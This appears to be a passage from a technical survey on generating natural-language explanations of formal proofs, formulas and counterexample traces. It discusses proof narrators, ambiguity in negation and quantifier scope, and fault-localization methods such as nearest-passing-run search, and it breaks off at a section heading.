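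Another solution is to follow the script of tactics that the user typed. The Nuprl narrator does this, finishing each branch of the user's proof before it starts the next. Coqatoo, a small narrator for Coq, also keeps the order and structure of the user's script, which the 1995 program did not necessarily do (Bedford, 2017). Whenever the proof introduces assumptions, Coqatoo adds a sentence beginning "Let us show that", so the reader knows what remains to be proved. But it still gives each routine step a full sentence. In Bedford's example, four of the thirteen sentences are "True, because it is one of our assumptions."

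Scripts have drawbacks too. Coqatoo handles only a few tactics, whereas the 1995 program worked on any proof. A script can also contain failed attempts and facts that the proof never uses, which was one reason for starting from terms. The order of a script is not always the one a person would choose for a reader, either. Miller (2025), in *From Lean to Natural Language and Back*, points out that many Lean tactics create side goals that the user handles later. A narrator has to move these back to where they belong in the tree.

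### A valid order can hide the idea

The main idea of PROVERB's fifteen-sentence proof about the group F and its subgroup U is that their unit elements both solve the equation u · X = u, which has only one solution in a group. PROVERB doesn't state this uniqueness until sentence 14. By then the reader has learned, in sentences of similar length, that U contains an element, that U is a subset of F, that F is a semigroup, and that several elements of U are also in F. The word "solution" first appears in sentence 10. Each step comes after the reasons for it, but for most of the proof the reader can't tell what the facts are for.

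A writer could fix this with an opening such as "We show that both unit elements solve the same equation. Since it has only one solution, they are equal." PROVERB's sentences could then follow in their existing order. The opening adds no mathematics, but it changes what the reader takes to be the main idea. Without it, the text makes both common mistakes of emphasis in proofs. It gives the decisive step no more space than the routine ones, and it states the goal of a subproof too late to help.

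Textbook authors do this too. Miller shows a passage from Walter Rudin's *Principles of Mathematical Analysis* in which Rudin chooses a number x without saying what he is trying to prove at that point. Miller and Patrick Massot have built a prototype that turns Lean proofs into web pages, where readers who get lost can leave the linear text to display the current goal or expand a step for more detail. The program still has to select what to show before readers click anything.

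Stating goals late matters more if Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, are right that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it. On that account, someone could verify all fifteen of PROVERB's sentences and still not understand the proof. A narrator can help by announcing the plan, but the formal source may not contain one. Rule-based narrators can announce only the plans their rules cover. For a proof by induction, for example, the sample text in *Activating Natural*, a page from an old Coq manual, gives the goal and the method before the cases. An LLM narrator can suggest a plan for any proof, but the proof may not follow it.

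### Summaries built along the proof tree

The Lean narrator that Hattrori and colleagues built first puts each step into English, then orders the steps from the inside out. When a Lean proof states and proves an intermediate claim, the sentences for the claim's proof form a branch. GPT-4.1-mini summarizes the innermost branches first, then uses those summaries to summarize the branches around them, and continues outward until it reaches the theorem.

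To test whether the tree helped, the researchers also had the model summarize all the step sentences in one pass. They compared the two methods on the 17 calculus proofs from their other experiment. They listed the key points in the textbook version of each proof, 108 across all the proofs, including definitions of variables, intermediate claims and their proofs, theorems used, and methods such as contradiction. A summary scored 1 for each key point it captured correctly and 0.5 for each it captured in part.

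| | Captured | Partly captured | Missed | Score | Seriously flawed texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the proof tree | 87 | 11 | 10 | 0.857 | 0 of 17 |
| In one pass | 85 | 10 | 13 | 0.833 | 4 of 17 |

The last column counts texts that added reasoning not found in the original proof, contained substantial logical inconsistencies, or did both. Nearly a quarter of the one-pass texts had such flaws, yet the two scores differ by only two and a half points out of 108.

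The flaws barely affect the score because it measures only whether items from a list appear in the text. Invented reasoning isn't on the list, so it lowers the score only if it replaces or spoils something that is. Every item also has the same weight. If each of the four flawed texts had lost one full point because of its flaw, the overall score would have dropped by less than 0.04, even though one bad step can invalidate a whole proof. The criteria don't cover order, so a text could present the right points in a confusing sequence and still score well.

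One of the 17 theorems is that the infimum (greatest lower bound) m of the positive real numbers is 0. The textbook proof starts with the fact that 0 is a lower bound, so m ≥ 0. If m were positive, m/2 would be in the set, so m/2 ≥ m. That gives m ≤ 0, a contradiction.

The one-pass summary shows that 0 is a lower bound but never states the conclusion m ≥ 0, which it later cites as a "prior conclusion". It also departs from the textbook's argument by deriving the contradiction from the fact that m/2 is in the set but smaller than m, so m can't be a lower bound. This argument is sound and arguably neater than the original. The summary built along the tree keeps the textbook's argument and states m ≥ 0 at the right point, though it includes some redundant detail.

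Hattrori and colleagues think the tree helps because the model gets a small group of related steps at a time, which makes it less likely to lose or invent information. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tree from the effect of shorter inputs. A third version that cut the steps into short chunks without regard to the tree would have helped to separate them. If input length was the main cause, the advantage may be smaller with current models, which handle long inputs much better.

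Following the tree doesn't guarantee that individual sentences are right, either. One of the paper's additional examples is a proof of Heron's formula, which gives the area of a triangle from the lengths of its sides. The generated text includes the claim that 2ab is nonnegative "since it appears multiplied by sin γ". This reasoning is invalid, since 2ab is nonnegative because a and b are lengths.

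The method can also misplace emphasis. Hattrori and colleagues compare repeated summarizing to a sieve that removes trivial details, and note that simple proofs keep too many of these because they are summarized only a few times. A complicated proof could instead lose important ideas, because an idea inside several nested claims is summarized several times, while a routine step at the top level is summarized once. How much of a step survives then depends partly on its depth in the tree. The researchers suggest marking important information so that the model keeps it, but someone or something would first have to identify it.

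### The same theorem by a different argument

Readers can rely on the proof checker to know that a theorem is true. They read an explanation to find out how the proof works, so a narrator that switches to another valid argument hasn't explained the proof. Lean can't detect the switch because it treats all proofs of the same statement as interchangeable.

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, studied this problem in the opposite direction, by translating Euclid's proofs into Lean. One of their examples is Proposition 6 of Book I, which is that a triangle ABC with equal angles at B and C has equal sides AB and AC. Euclid argues by contradiction. He supposes that AB is longer and marks a point D on AB so that DB is as long as AC. The triangles DBC and ACB then have two equal sides with an equal angle between them, so they are equal by an earlier proposition.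 But DBC is only a part of ACB, so the two can't be equal.

A much shorter proof is to turn the triangle over and lay it on itself, so that B and C change places. Because the two angles are equal, AB lands on AC. Lean accepts this as a proof of Proposition 6, but it has no contradiction and no point D. An earlier project, LeanEuclid, came closer to Euclid's argument but left many of his sentences without a formal counterpart and used an automatic search to fill in the reasoning.

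Mao and colleagues set out five conditions that a formal proof must meet to follow Euclid's argument:

| Condition | Requirement | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The segments of Euclid's text, joined in order, make up the whole proof | Script |
| Atomicity | Each segment makes one claim, along with any assumptions it uses | People |
| Atomic faithfulness | The formal version of each claim and assumption matches the English | People |
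| Order | The formal claims follow the order of the text, though other steps may come between them | Script |
| Citation | Any proposition that a segment cites appears in the formal proof before that segment's claim | Script |

They describe these conditions as necessary but not sufficient, since a proof could meet all five and still miss something the author intended. In a blinded comparison with LeanEuclid, 14 reviewers completed 127 reviews and judged the new proofs closer to the textbook in 73% of comparisons. This result supports the conditions as a description of what people look for, at least in elementary geometry.

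Following the argument also exposed errors that a program would have missed if it had found its own valid proof instead. In Book III, the English edition justifies cutting a line in half by citing a proposition about cutting an angle in half. In another test, an AI-written proof of a true theorem about isosceles triangles claimed that a certain angle was a right angle, and Mao and colleagues' system proved that claim false.

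Most of these conditions also make sense for a narrator, which starts from the formal proof and writes the text. The narrator can leave out formal steps, but each claim in its text should match something in the source. Checking this would catch the invented reasoning that Hattrori and colleagues' list of key points missed. The order condition is too strict for a narrator, though, because a proof tree allows many orders, while Euclid's text has only one. A good narrator may rearrange branches or announce a goal early, but it has to preserve which reasons support which claims. For example, a narrator explaining Euclid's proof of Proposition 6 can mention the contradiction at the start or build up to it. But if its source is the proof that turns the triangle over, an explanation that introduces the point D describes a different proof.

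## Wording formulas: negation, quantifiers and scope

After choosing and ordering the steps of a proof, a narrator has to turn each formula into a sentence. Formulas use brackets to show what each "not", "every" and "or" applies to, but English doesn't, so a narrator can follow its wording rules correctly and still produce a sentence with a second meaning that the formula lacks.

### Building a sentence from its parts

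Most narrators word formulas compositionally, which means that they word the parts first and then combine the results by fixed rules. Ranta's Informath starts from these rules, in which ∨ means "or", ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there exists":

| Formula | Sentence |
|---|---|
| A ∧ B | A and B |
| A ∨ B | A or B |
| A → B | if A, then B |
| ¬A | it is not the case that A |
| ∀x B | for all x, B |
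| ∃x B | there exists an x such that B |

Informath translates ∀n (even(n) ∨ odd(n)), where n is a natural number, as "for all natural numbers n, n is even or n is odd". It translates even(n) as "n is even" and odd(n) as "n is odd", joins them with "or", and puts the quantifier in front.

Informath builds a tree of phrases in Grammatical Framework instead of pasting these strings together directly. Grammatical Framework divides a grammar into an abstract syntax, which lists the ways to build a phrase, such as combining an adjective with a subject, and a concrete syntax for each language, which spells the phrase out. The English syntax handles the choice between "is" and "are", and the French one also matches the adjective to the subject's gender. The formulas come from Dedukti, a minimal formal language. Other programs translate code from Lean, Rocq and Agda into Dedukti, so Informath needs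 only one set of rules for all three proof assistants.

The words for individual concepts come from a symbol table that users can extend. The entry for divisibility, for example, offers "#1 divides #2" and "#2 is divisible by #1", where the numbers stand for the two arguments. If a user swaps the numbers by mistake, every sentence about divisibility is reversed, such as "6 divides 3" instead of "3 divides 6", but correcting the entry fixes them all. Ranta argues that it is better to check a limited list of entries than an unlimited amount of LLM output.

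### Merging sentences

The sentence "for all natural numbers n, n is even or n is odd" is clumsy, and it can also be parsed as (∀n even(n)) ∨ odd(n), where "for all" covers only the words before "or". Informath can rule out this second parse because the last n would refer to nothing. It can also avoid the problem through aggregation, which merges the two statements about n into "n is even or odd".

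After the merger, n occurs only once, so the quantifier can replace it as the subject, which gives "every natural number is even or odd". The merger has to come first because if the program replaced both occurrences of n in the longer sentence, it would produce "every natural number is even or every natural number is odd". This is false, since 1 is not even and 2 is not odd.

Informath can also merge subjects, turning "x is prime and y is prime" into "x and y are prime". This doesn't work for properties that belong to a group as a whole. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0) are each linearly independent on their own, as any nonzero vector is, but "(1, 0) and (2, 0) are linearly independent" is false because one is twice the other. The symbol table records which properties apply to groups, and Ranta says someone should check these entries against the formal code.

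With all these options, Informath often produces thousands of wordings for one statement. It ranks them by a penalty that depends on features such as length, the depth of the phrase tree, and the number of other ways to parse the sentence. Ranta suggests that a language model could do the ranking instead. The model could not add false content, because it would only choose among wordings that Informath had built from the formula.

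That would be a good use of an LLM, but the LLM could still choose a misleading sentence. Informath guarantees that the phrase tree behind each wording matches the formula, but readers see only the words, and the same words can fit several trees.

### What "not" applies to

The basic rules turn ¬(odd(n) ∧ prime(n)) into "it is not the case that n is odd and n is prime". They produce exactly the same sentence from (¬odd(n)) ∧ prime(n), in which the negation covers only "n is odd". Four numbers show how the formulas differ:

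| n | Odd | Prime | ¬(odd ∧ prime) | (¬odd) ∧ prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | yes | true | true |
| 3 | yes | yes | false | false |
| 4 | no | no | true | false |
| 9 | yes | no | true | false |

A reader who tried only 2 and 3 would not notice the ambiguity. The reader needs to try a number that isn't prime, such as 9, to tell the readings apart.

Aggregation removes the scope ambiguity for ¬(odd(n) ∧ prime(n)), giving "it is not the case that n is odd and prime". For (¬odd(n)) ∧ prime(n), Informath attaches the negation to the verb, giving "n is not odd and n is prime". It should not aggregate this sentence, because the result, "n is not odd and prime", is ambiguous again.

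Sentences that mix "and" with "or" can be similarly ambiguous. For n = 11, the sentence "n is even and n is prime or n is greater than 10" is true if read as (even ∧ prime) ∨ greater, but false if read as even ∧ (prime ∨ greater). A program could always bind "and" more tightly than "or", as many programming languages do, but Ranta points out that some readers won't know this rule.

Informath can instead use "either" as an opening bracket. "Either n is even and n is prime or n is greater than 10" has the first structure, and "n is even and either n is prime or n is greater than 10" has the second. But people often take "either … or" to mean "but not both", whereas ∨ allows both. When both alternatives are possible, the narrator may need to add "or both".

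### "Every" and "some" with "not"

Ranta uses four formulas to show what goes wrong when a sentence contains both a quantifier and a negation. The third column of this table shows whether each formula is true when the only numbers are 1 and 2.

| Formula | Ambiguous sentence | True of 1 and 2? | Safer sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬∀n even(n) | Every number is not even. | yes | It is not the case that every number is even. |
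| ∀n ¬even(n) | Every number is not even. | no | Every number is odd. |
| ¬∃n even(n) | Some number is not even. | no | It is not the case that some number is even. |
| ∃n ¬even(n) | Some number is not even. | yes | Some number is odd. |

Ranta informally polled readers on the sentence "every number is not even" and found that they disagree. Some took it to mean that not all numbers are even, while others preferred the reading that none are. Ranta reported no figures, but disagreement among just a few readers is a good reason to avoid the sentence. Informath does not generate it, although its grammar can still recognize it in text that people have written.

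"No number is even" is another safe option. It can mean either ∀n ¬even(n) or ¬∃n even(n), but these formulas are equivalent, so the ambiguity matters only to readers who care about the form of the proof, which differs between the two.

Rewording "no number is even" as "every number is odd" is safe only because "odd" means exactly "not even" for whole numbers. A narrator that treated "negative" as the opposite of "positive" in the same way would turn "no number in the list is positive" into "every number in the list is negative", which is false if the list contains 0. Ranta leaves checking pairs of opposites against their formal definitions to future work.

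A sentence with two quantifiers can be ambiguous even without a negation. "Every first-degree equation has a real solution" normally means ∀e ∃x, so each equation can have its own solution. The words also allow ∃x ∀e, where one number solves every equation. For the equations x − 1 = 0 and x − 2 = 0, the first reading is true and the second is false, since each equation has a solution but no number solves both. Few mathematicians would misread the sentence, because they know which claim is plausible. A reader new to the subject might not know, and neither reading is obviously right when the formula describes an unfamiliar machine.

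The problem gets worse if one quantifier comes at the end. In Ranta's example, "for all numbers m, mn is even for some number n", both readings are true because any even n works for every m, so a mistake about scope would go unnoticed. But "for all numbers m, n is greater than m for some number n" is true if n can depend on m, but false if a single n has to exceed every number.

Splitting the sentence removes the ambiguity: "Let m be a natural number. Then n is greater than m for some number n." The first sentence fixes m, so the reader knows that n can depend on it.

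### Equivalent formulas and the sentences they produce

The formulas ¬∀n even(n) and ∃n ¬even(n) are logically equivalent, so a narrator given one could use the sentence for the other. Should it do so, and how would it find the equivalent formula with the best sentence?

Douglas Appelt and Stuart Shieber encountered this question while building a text generator called GENESYS, and Appelt described it in print in 1987. GENESYS had a planner, which decided what to communicate and expressed it as a formula, and a separate component that knew the grammar. Shieber (1993), in *The Problem of Logical-Form Equivalence*, gives the following example. A grammar pairs each sentence with one formula, which Shieber calls its canonical logical form:

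| Sentence | Order of the conditions on x in its formula |
|---|---|
| John threw a large red ball. | large, red, ball |
| John threw a red ball that is large. | red, ball, large |
| John threw a large ball that is red. | large, ball, red |

Now suppose the planner supplies the conditions in the order ball, large, red. The meaning is the same, but none of the three sentences is paired with that exact formula, so a generator that looked only for an exact match would produce nothing. To produce a sentence, a generator has to detect that all three fit and then select one. The planner could avoid the problem by supplying the conditions in the right order, but it would then need information about the grammar, and the two components were separated so that the planner could work without it.

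Recognizing equivalent formulas is hard, partly because there are often so many of them. Three conditions have six possible orders, and ten have over three million. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", no algorithm can decide in every case whether two formulas are equivalent. Weaker logics have such algorithms, and a program can also rewrite every formula into a standard form. But the standard form is useful for generating a sentence only if it is the one the grammar pairs with that sentence.

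Logical equivalence isn't quite the right test of whether one sentence can replace another. Adding "and either it is raining or it is not raining" to Shieber's sentence "Clapton led Derek and the Dominos" gives a logically equivalent sentence, but nobody would use the two interchangeably. "Clapton was the leader of Derek and the Dominos" is a good substitute, but a program can't show that it is equivalent to the original by logic alone. The program also needs the fact that to lead a band is to be its leader.

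Other researchers had claimed to solve the problem with a weaker notion of equivalence. One group, for instance, counted formulas as equivalent only if they contained the same conditions, in any order or grouping. Shieber replied that the extreme version of this approach would count only identical formulas as equivalent. The generator's job would then be easy, but the planner would again need information about which formula the grammar required. GENESYS itself used a list of rewriting rules, which Shieber calls an expedient.

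In 1988 Shieber called the problem "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would require solving the general problem of representing knowledge. In 1993 he explained that this was a claim about practice, since someone might yet invent a suitable representation. He was agnostic about whether a full solution was possible, but not optimistic. He saw the difficulty as mainly philosophical, because a full solution needs a precise account of when two expressions mean the same thing. Approximate solutions could still be useful.

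Informath largely avoids the problem by staying close to the formula it receives. All its wordings must translate back to that same formula, not just to a logically equivalent one. This keeps the text faithful, but an awkward formula produces an awkward sentence. If a program writes "the doors are closed and the lift is not overloaded" as ¬(¬closed ∨ overloaded), a narrator that preserves its structure will produce something like "it is not the case that the doors are not closed or the lift is overloaded". An LLM narrator might well give the simpler version, but the reader can't tell from the sentence whether the model simplified the formula correctly.

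### Stating that a requirement failed

A narrator must rewrite formulas to report that something is false. *Generating Quantifiers and Negation to Explain Homework Testing* (Perry and Shan, 2010) describes work on this problem with Prograder, a program that checks programming homework. An instructor writes a requirement in a small subset of English, such as "every source file compiles". Prograder uses Grammatical Framework to translate the requirement into a formula that is also runnable Python code. It runs the code on a student's files, records the facts that decided the result, and translates those facts back into English.

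When a student fails a requirement, Prograder has to state the requirement's negation. Adding "not" to the verb often gives the wrong result. Suppose the requirement is "a source file defines main()". If foo.c defines main() and bar.c does not, the requirement is met, but "a source file does not define main()" is also true. The correct negation is "no source file defines main()".

For the requirement "every text file mentions no source file", simply putting "not" in front gives "not every text file mentions no source file". This is correct but hard to follow. Prograder simplifies it with De Morgan's laws, which swap "every" with "some", and "and" with "or", as a negation moves past them. With t for a text file and s for a source file, the steps are:

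1. ¬∀t ¬∃s mentions(t, s)
2. ∃t ¬¬∃s mentions(t, s)
3. ∃t ∃s mentions(t, s)

The two negations in step 2 cancel, and the program can write "a text file mentions a source file".

Grammatical Framework can join pieces of text but can't inspect a formula and rewrite it. Perry and Shan therefore store each quantified phrase with its counterpart, so the entry for "every source file" also contains the material for "a source file". A marker in the entry records whether a negation applies. They connect the framework's inability to treat equivalent formulas as equal with Shieber's problem, and they respond by allowing only one form, in which "not" applies directly to basic facts such as "foo.c compiles".

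This works because Prograder's English has only a few verbs and its quantifiers are always interpreted in the order they appear. "Every text file mentions a source file" therefore allows one text file to mention foo.c and another to mention bar.c. An instructor who wanted every text file to mention the same source file would have to word the requirement differently.

### Mistakes that students make with formulas

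Even an unambiguous sentence can be easy to misread. The best large-scale evidence comes from logic students who translated English sentences into formulas, the reverse of a narrator's task. *An Empirical Study of Errors in Translating Natural Language into Logic* (Barker-Plummer, Cox and colleagues, 2008) examines an exercise from the textbook *Language, Proof and Logic* with twenty sentences about solid shapes, such as "a is a tetrahedron only if it is in front of b". An automatic grader uses a theorem prover to accept any formula equivalent to the expected answer.

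From 2000 to 2007, students submitted the exercise more than 74,000 times, and 57% of the submissions contained at least one mistake. The percentage is high partly because each submission covers twenty sentences. In a collection of 2.3 million individual translations, about 12% were wrong, according to Barker-Plummer, Dale and Cox, in *Using edit distance to analyse errors in a natural language to logic translation corpus*. These were the most common mistakes in the twenty-sentence exercise:

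| Mistake | Share of all errors |
|---|---|
| Reversing a conditional (B → A for A → B) | 25.9% |
| Writing "if and only if" for "if" | 18.1% |
| Writing "if" for "if and only if" | 11.7% |
| Adding, dropping or misplacing a negation | 9.2% |
| Giving a connective the wrong scope | 5.6% |
| Leaving out the brackets that show scope | 4.9% |

Conditionals account for more than half of the errors, while negation and scope together account for about a fifth. The exercise had no quantifiers, so it can't show whether "every" and "some" would have caused more errors.

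Wording made a large difference to students' errors. "If a is a tetrahedron then it is in front of d" and "a is a tetrahedron only if it is in front of b" have the same logical form, but 12% of the wrong answers for the first sentence used "if and only if", compared with 58% for the second. Students also reversed conditionals more often when the condition came last, as in "c is to the right of a, provided it is small", than when it came first (66% versus 43%). Word order is only part of the explanation, because students still reversed sentences that stated the condition first, where copying the word order gives the right answer.

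These results don't prove that the students misunderstood the English, since some may have understood it and chosen the wrong symbol. Still, a narrator can easily reduce the risk of misunderstanding by writing "if … then" and putting the condition first.

Readers will still sometimes take "if" to mean "if and only if", because everyday English encourages it. The paper cites the promise "if you read this, I'll buy you lunch", which suggests that there will be no lunch otherwise. Mathematicians add to the problem by writing "if" in definitions when they mean "if and only if". Informath follows this custom in its definition of divisibility: "n is divisible by m, if n = km" for some natural number k.

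A reader who took "if" to mean "if and only if" would misread the lift's rule, "if the doors are closed and the lift is not overloaded, the motor runs". They would conclude that the motor stops when the doors open, so the earlier counterexample, in which the motor runs with the doors open, would look impossible. A careful narrator could add "the rule does not specify what happens otherwise".

The grader in the 2008 study told students only that their formula was not equivalent to an expected answer. A narrator could give better feedback by putting the student's formula into words. A student who reversed the tetrahedron sentence would see "if a is in front of d, then a is a tetrahedron" and could compare it with the original. The linguist Dan Flickinger generated English paraphrases of formulas for logic students with the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-written grammar. *Identifying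 and Explaining (Non-)Equivalence of First-Order Logic Formulas* (Vehlken, Zeume and colleagues, 2026) presents methods for testing whether a student's formula is equivalent to the intended one and, if it isn't, explaining why.

### What is known about LLM errors

The most direct recent evidence on language models comes from T5, a small model that Google released in 2019. Jia (2026), in *FOL2NS*, fine-tuned it on pairs of formulas and English sentences written by experts, then had it translate randomly generated formulas, some with several nested quantifiers. The output was nearly always grammatical, but fewer than half of the sentences fully preserved the logical structure. The model often turned "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both) into an ordinary "or".

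The paper's opening example contains an error of this sort, although Jia presents it as an illustration of the method. Part of the formula is ¬lives(c) ∨ ¬thoughtful(c), which means chef c either doesn't live in a certain zone or isn't thoughtful, or both. The model wrote that "the chef neither lives in the zone nor is thoughtful", which would be correct for ¬lives(c) ∧ ¬thoughtful(c). A chef who lives in the zone but isn't thoughtful fits the formula but contradicts the sentence.

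Jia also prints ten sample outputs for the random formulas, and three of them lose or reverse a statement's polarity. In one, the formula requires everyone to travel somewhere, but the sentence begins "No man travels to another city". Another turns "does not study" into "studies".

We can't apply these results to current LLMs, because T5 is tiny by today's standards and the random formulas describe situations that make little sense, such as a specialist who adopts a bear. The figure of under half comes from Jia's own reading, since these formulas had no reference translations. For the formulas that did, Jia used BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases the output shares with the reference. BLEU is a poor measure of logical accuracy, because dropping one "not" from a long sentence barely changes the overlap.

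The calculus experiment by Hattrori and colleagues used a more recent model, but its count of false explanations doesn't separate errors of negation or scope from other mistakes. Most other recent evidence is about translating English into logic. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025, translate 303 reasoning problems into Lean and then try to prove the conclusions. They examined 124 wrong answers from runs in which the model did both at once. An LLM judge found the translation faithful in 95 of these, so translation errors caused at most a minority of the wrong answers.

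However, the judge could miss errors. In one case DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. In another it translated a premise about medals won in Tokyo as the conclusion it was supposed to prove, which made the proof trivial. Both translations got ordinary content words wrong but kept "not" and "every" intact. Lean accepted the proofs because it doesn't check translations.

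Smaller models have trouble with logical words. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) lists missing and misplaced quantifiers among the common syntax errors in their formulas. A parser can detect some of these errors, but not a wrong meaning in a well-formed formula. *LOGICPO* (2025) found that models sometimes translate "either … or" as the inclusive ∨ and still get the right final answer. One example begins "James either takes the database course or has a part-time job". The mistake doesn't affect the answer if nothing else in the problem depends on whether James could do both.

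These findings don't provide an error rate for LLM narrators, because translating English into logic and logic into English are difficult in different ways. A model translating into logic has to work out a structure that the sentence may leave unclear. A narrator is given the whole structure, which should make its job easier, but it has to express that structure in a language where "every number is not even" has two meanings. A current model could interpret the formula correctly and still produce that ambiguous sentence.

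Researchers who need reliable wording check a model's output before accepting it. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to turn 2,880 formal reasoning problems into English for a benchmark. It then had a model translate each text back into logic and ran a prover on the result, repeating the process until the answer matched the original. As the sentence about James shows, a matching answer doesn't guarantee a matching formula. To measure how often LLM narrators make these mistakes, researchers would have to compare the formulas themselves and count errors in negation, quantifiers and conditionals separately.

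## Finding the cause of failure in a counterexample

A narrator could put every state of a counterexample trace into accurate English without explaining the failure, because the trace records what happened but doesn't mark the source of the error. As Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues point out in *A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation* (2021), a counterexample is only the symptom of a fault. Traces are also often long, and many of their states and variables have nothing to do with the failure.

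A person or program has to identify the cause of a failure before a narrator can give it the right emphasis. Several programs do this, but they can return different causes for the same trace.

### A gate that comes down too late

Take a railway crossing with a gate and a sensor that detects trains. The required property is "whenever a train is on the crossing, the gate is down". The model of the crossing has four rules:

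- A train spends at least two states approaching before it enters the crossing, and it may take longer.
- If a train is approaching or on the crossing and the sensor is working, the controller's order in the next state is "lower". Otherwise it is "raise".
- The gate follows each order one state later.
- The sensor can fail in any state and recover in the next.

A model checker might return this counterexample:

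| State | Train | Sensor | Order | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | away | working | raise | up |
| 1 | away | working | raise | up |
| 2 | approaching | failed | raise | up |
| 3 | approaching | working | raise | up |
| 4 | on crossing | working | lower | up |
| 5 | on crossing | working | lower | down |

The property fails in state 4 because the gate was still up when the train arrived. The sensor missed the train in state 2, so the order in state 3 was still "raise" and the gate came down one state too late.

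Most people would blame the sensor, but the property also failed because the gate was up and because the train arrived when it did. If the train had arrived one state later, the gate would have been down in time.

### Comparing the failure with runs that pass

Programmers often debug by comparing a failing run with one that works. *From Symptom to Cause* (Ball, Naik and Rajamani, 2003) automates this for SLAM, a Microsoft model checker for C programs. The algorithm reports the steps of a failing run that occur in no passing run.

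In their first example, a program must alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. The failing run goes through lines 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the only passing run goes through lines 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. Line 4 is the only line in the failing run that the passing run skips, and it is where the programmer forgot to release the lock. The algorithm then blocks line 4 and runs the model checker again, which reveals a second mistake on line 8. Users get one trace for each cause instead of many traces with the same cause.

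Suppose a program simulates the crossing, with one line of code for each possible event. Every line that executes in the gate trace also executes in some passing run. For example, the sensor can fail harmlessly when no train is near, and the controller orders "raise" whenever the track is empty. The algorithm would therefore report nothing. Ball and colleagues call this problem coincidental correctness.

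They also describe a variant that compares variable values as well as lines. The steps up to state 3 all occur in the passing run with the slower train. The step from state 3 to state 4 occurs in no passing run, because state 4 violates the property. The variant would therefore point to the train entering the crossing. It marks everything from the cause onward, so it would also highlight the rest of the trace.

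Ball and colleagues checked 30 Windows device drivers against two properties and got 15 failing traces. The line-based algorithm found the cause in 11 of them, narrowing traces of 44 to 248 steps to between one and seven. The researchers confirmed each cause by hand. Three of the four misses were cases of coincidental correctness. In the fourth, SLAM's simplified model of the program allowed a passing run that the real program could not perform.

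Groce and Visser's method, part of NASA's model checker Java PathFinder, compares runs that end in the error with runs that don't. *Error Explanation and Fault Localization with Distance Metrics* (Groce, 2005) explains that the tool explores runs similar to the counterexample, keeps those that reach the same point and take the same action, and then sorts them by whether they end in the error.

In the gate example, the action is the train entering the crossing in state 4. If we keep the train's movements fixed and let the sensor either work or fail in each of states 0 to 3, there are 16 possible runs. The gate is up in state 4 in all eight runs where the sensor fails in state 2 and in none of the others. Within each group of eight, the sensor works in states 0, 1 and 3 in some runs and fails in others, so the comparison singles out the failure in state 2.

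But the tool collects only some of the possible runs. Suppose it found only the original trace and a passing run in which the sensor failed in state 0. The sensor would then differ between the two runs in states 0 and 2, so comparing them could not show which difference mattered.

### The nearest passing run

Groce's own method avoids irrelevant differences by searching for the passing run that is most similar to the failing one. This requires a measure of similarity. Write each run as a list of n values in a fixed order. For runs a and b, let Δ(i) be 0 if the two runs have the same value in position i, and 1 if they don't. The distance between them is the number of differences:

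d(a, b) = Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(n)

Real programs contain loops and branches, so two runs may not have matching lists. CBMC, the model checker Groce used, therefore unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and gives every assignment its own name. It turns the program into constraints, and a solver then searches for values that meet them, satisfy the property and make d as small as possible.

The gate trace has 24 values, four in each of six states. If the sensor works in state 2, three of them change:

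| Value | Failing run | Passing run |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in state 2 | failed | working |
| Order in state 3 | raise | lower |
| Gate in state 4 | up | down |

The distance is 3, and the differences give a readable account of the failure. But the nearest passing run is at a distance of 1. In that run, the train is still approaching in state 4 and enters the crossing in state 5. This single change suggests only that the train should have come later.

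Groce calls this the implication-antecedent problem. A property of the form "whenever A, B" can't fail in a state where A is false, so the search may remove A if that takes fewer changes than bringing about B. The remedy is to add an assumption, in this case that the train is on the crossing in state 4. The gate then has to be down in state 4, which requires the order "lower" in state 3 and a working sensor in state 2. The run with three differences is now the nearest.

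The same thing happened with part of TCAS, a system that warns pilots about possible collisions. One faulty version had > instead of ≥ on line 100. The property was that TCAS should not tell a pilot to climb if descending would keep the aircraft safely apart and climbing would not. The first nearest run had a different input, which made descending unsafe. Once Groce added the assumption that descending was the better choice, the first computed value to change was on line 100.

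Some differences between two runs are only side effects. If the crossing had a panel light that repeated the controller's order, the light would change too, even though the property doesn't depend on it. Groce removes such differences with a second search, called Δ-slicing, which lets each changed item return to its value in the failing run, provided the property still holds. In a small program that finds the smallest and largest of three numbers, slicing cut five differences to three and kept the one that led to the faulty line.

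### What Lewis's theory adds

Groce based the method on the philosopher David Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation. On this theory, an effect depends on a cause if, in the possible worlds most like ours where the cause is absent, the effect is absent too. Critics have objected that there is no clear way to measure how alike two possible worlds are. Program runs are easier to compare because we can count their differences.

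In Groce's version, a failure in run a depends on a condition c if c is true in a and some passing run without c is closer to a than any failing run without c.

Let c be the sensor's failure in state 2. A passing run without c has three differences from the original run. The property can still fail without c if the sensor fails in state 3 instead, so that the gate comes down in state 4 and goes up again in state 5 with the train still on the crossing. That run has six differences from the original, and no failing run without c is closer. Since 3 is less than 6, the property's failure depends on c.

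The failure also depends on the train being on the crossing in state 4, because the run with the slower train avoids the failure at a distance of only 1. Lewis's test accepts both causes and doesn't rank them. Groce therefore sees the test as a way to settle arguments about a suspected cause, and uses the nearest run to find possible causes. Even a cause that passes the test may be useless. For instance, the complete set of inputs may count as a cause of a program's failure.

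The test can still reveal how the values in a run compare with one another, which often matters more than the values themselves and which a list of changed values doesn't show. Groce therefore had the program propose comparisons between variables and test whether the failure depended on them. For the TCAS fault, one result was that the aircraft's separation exactly equaled the safe threshold. A programmer who knew this and that the fault was on line 100 could quickly see that > should be ≥. The tests took 74 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for the nearest run.

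### How close the explanations come to the fault

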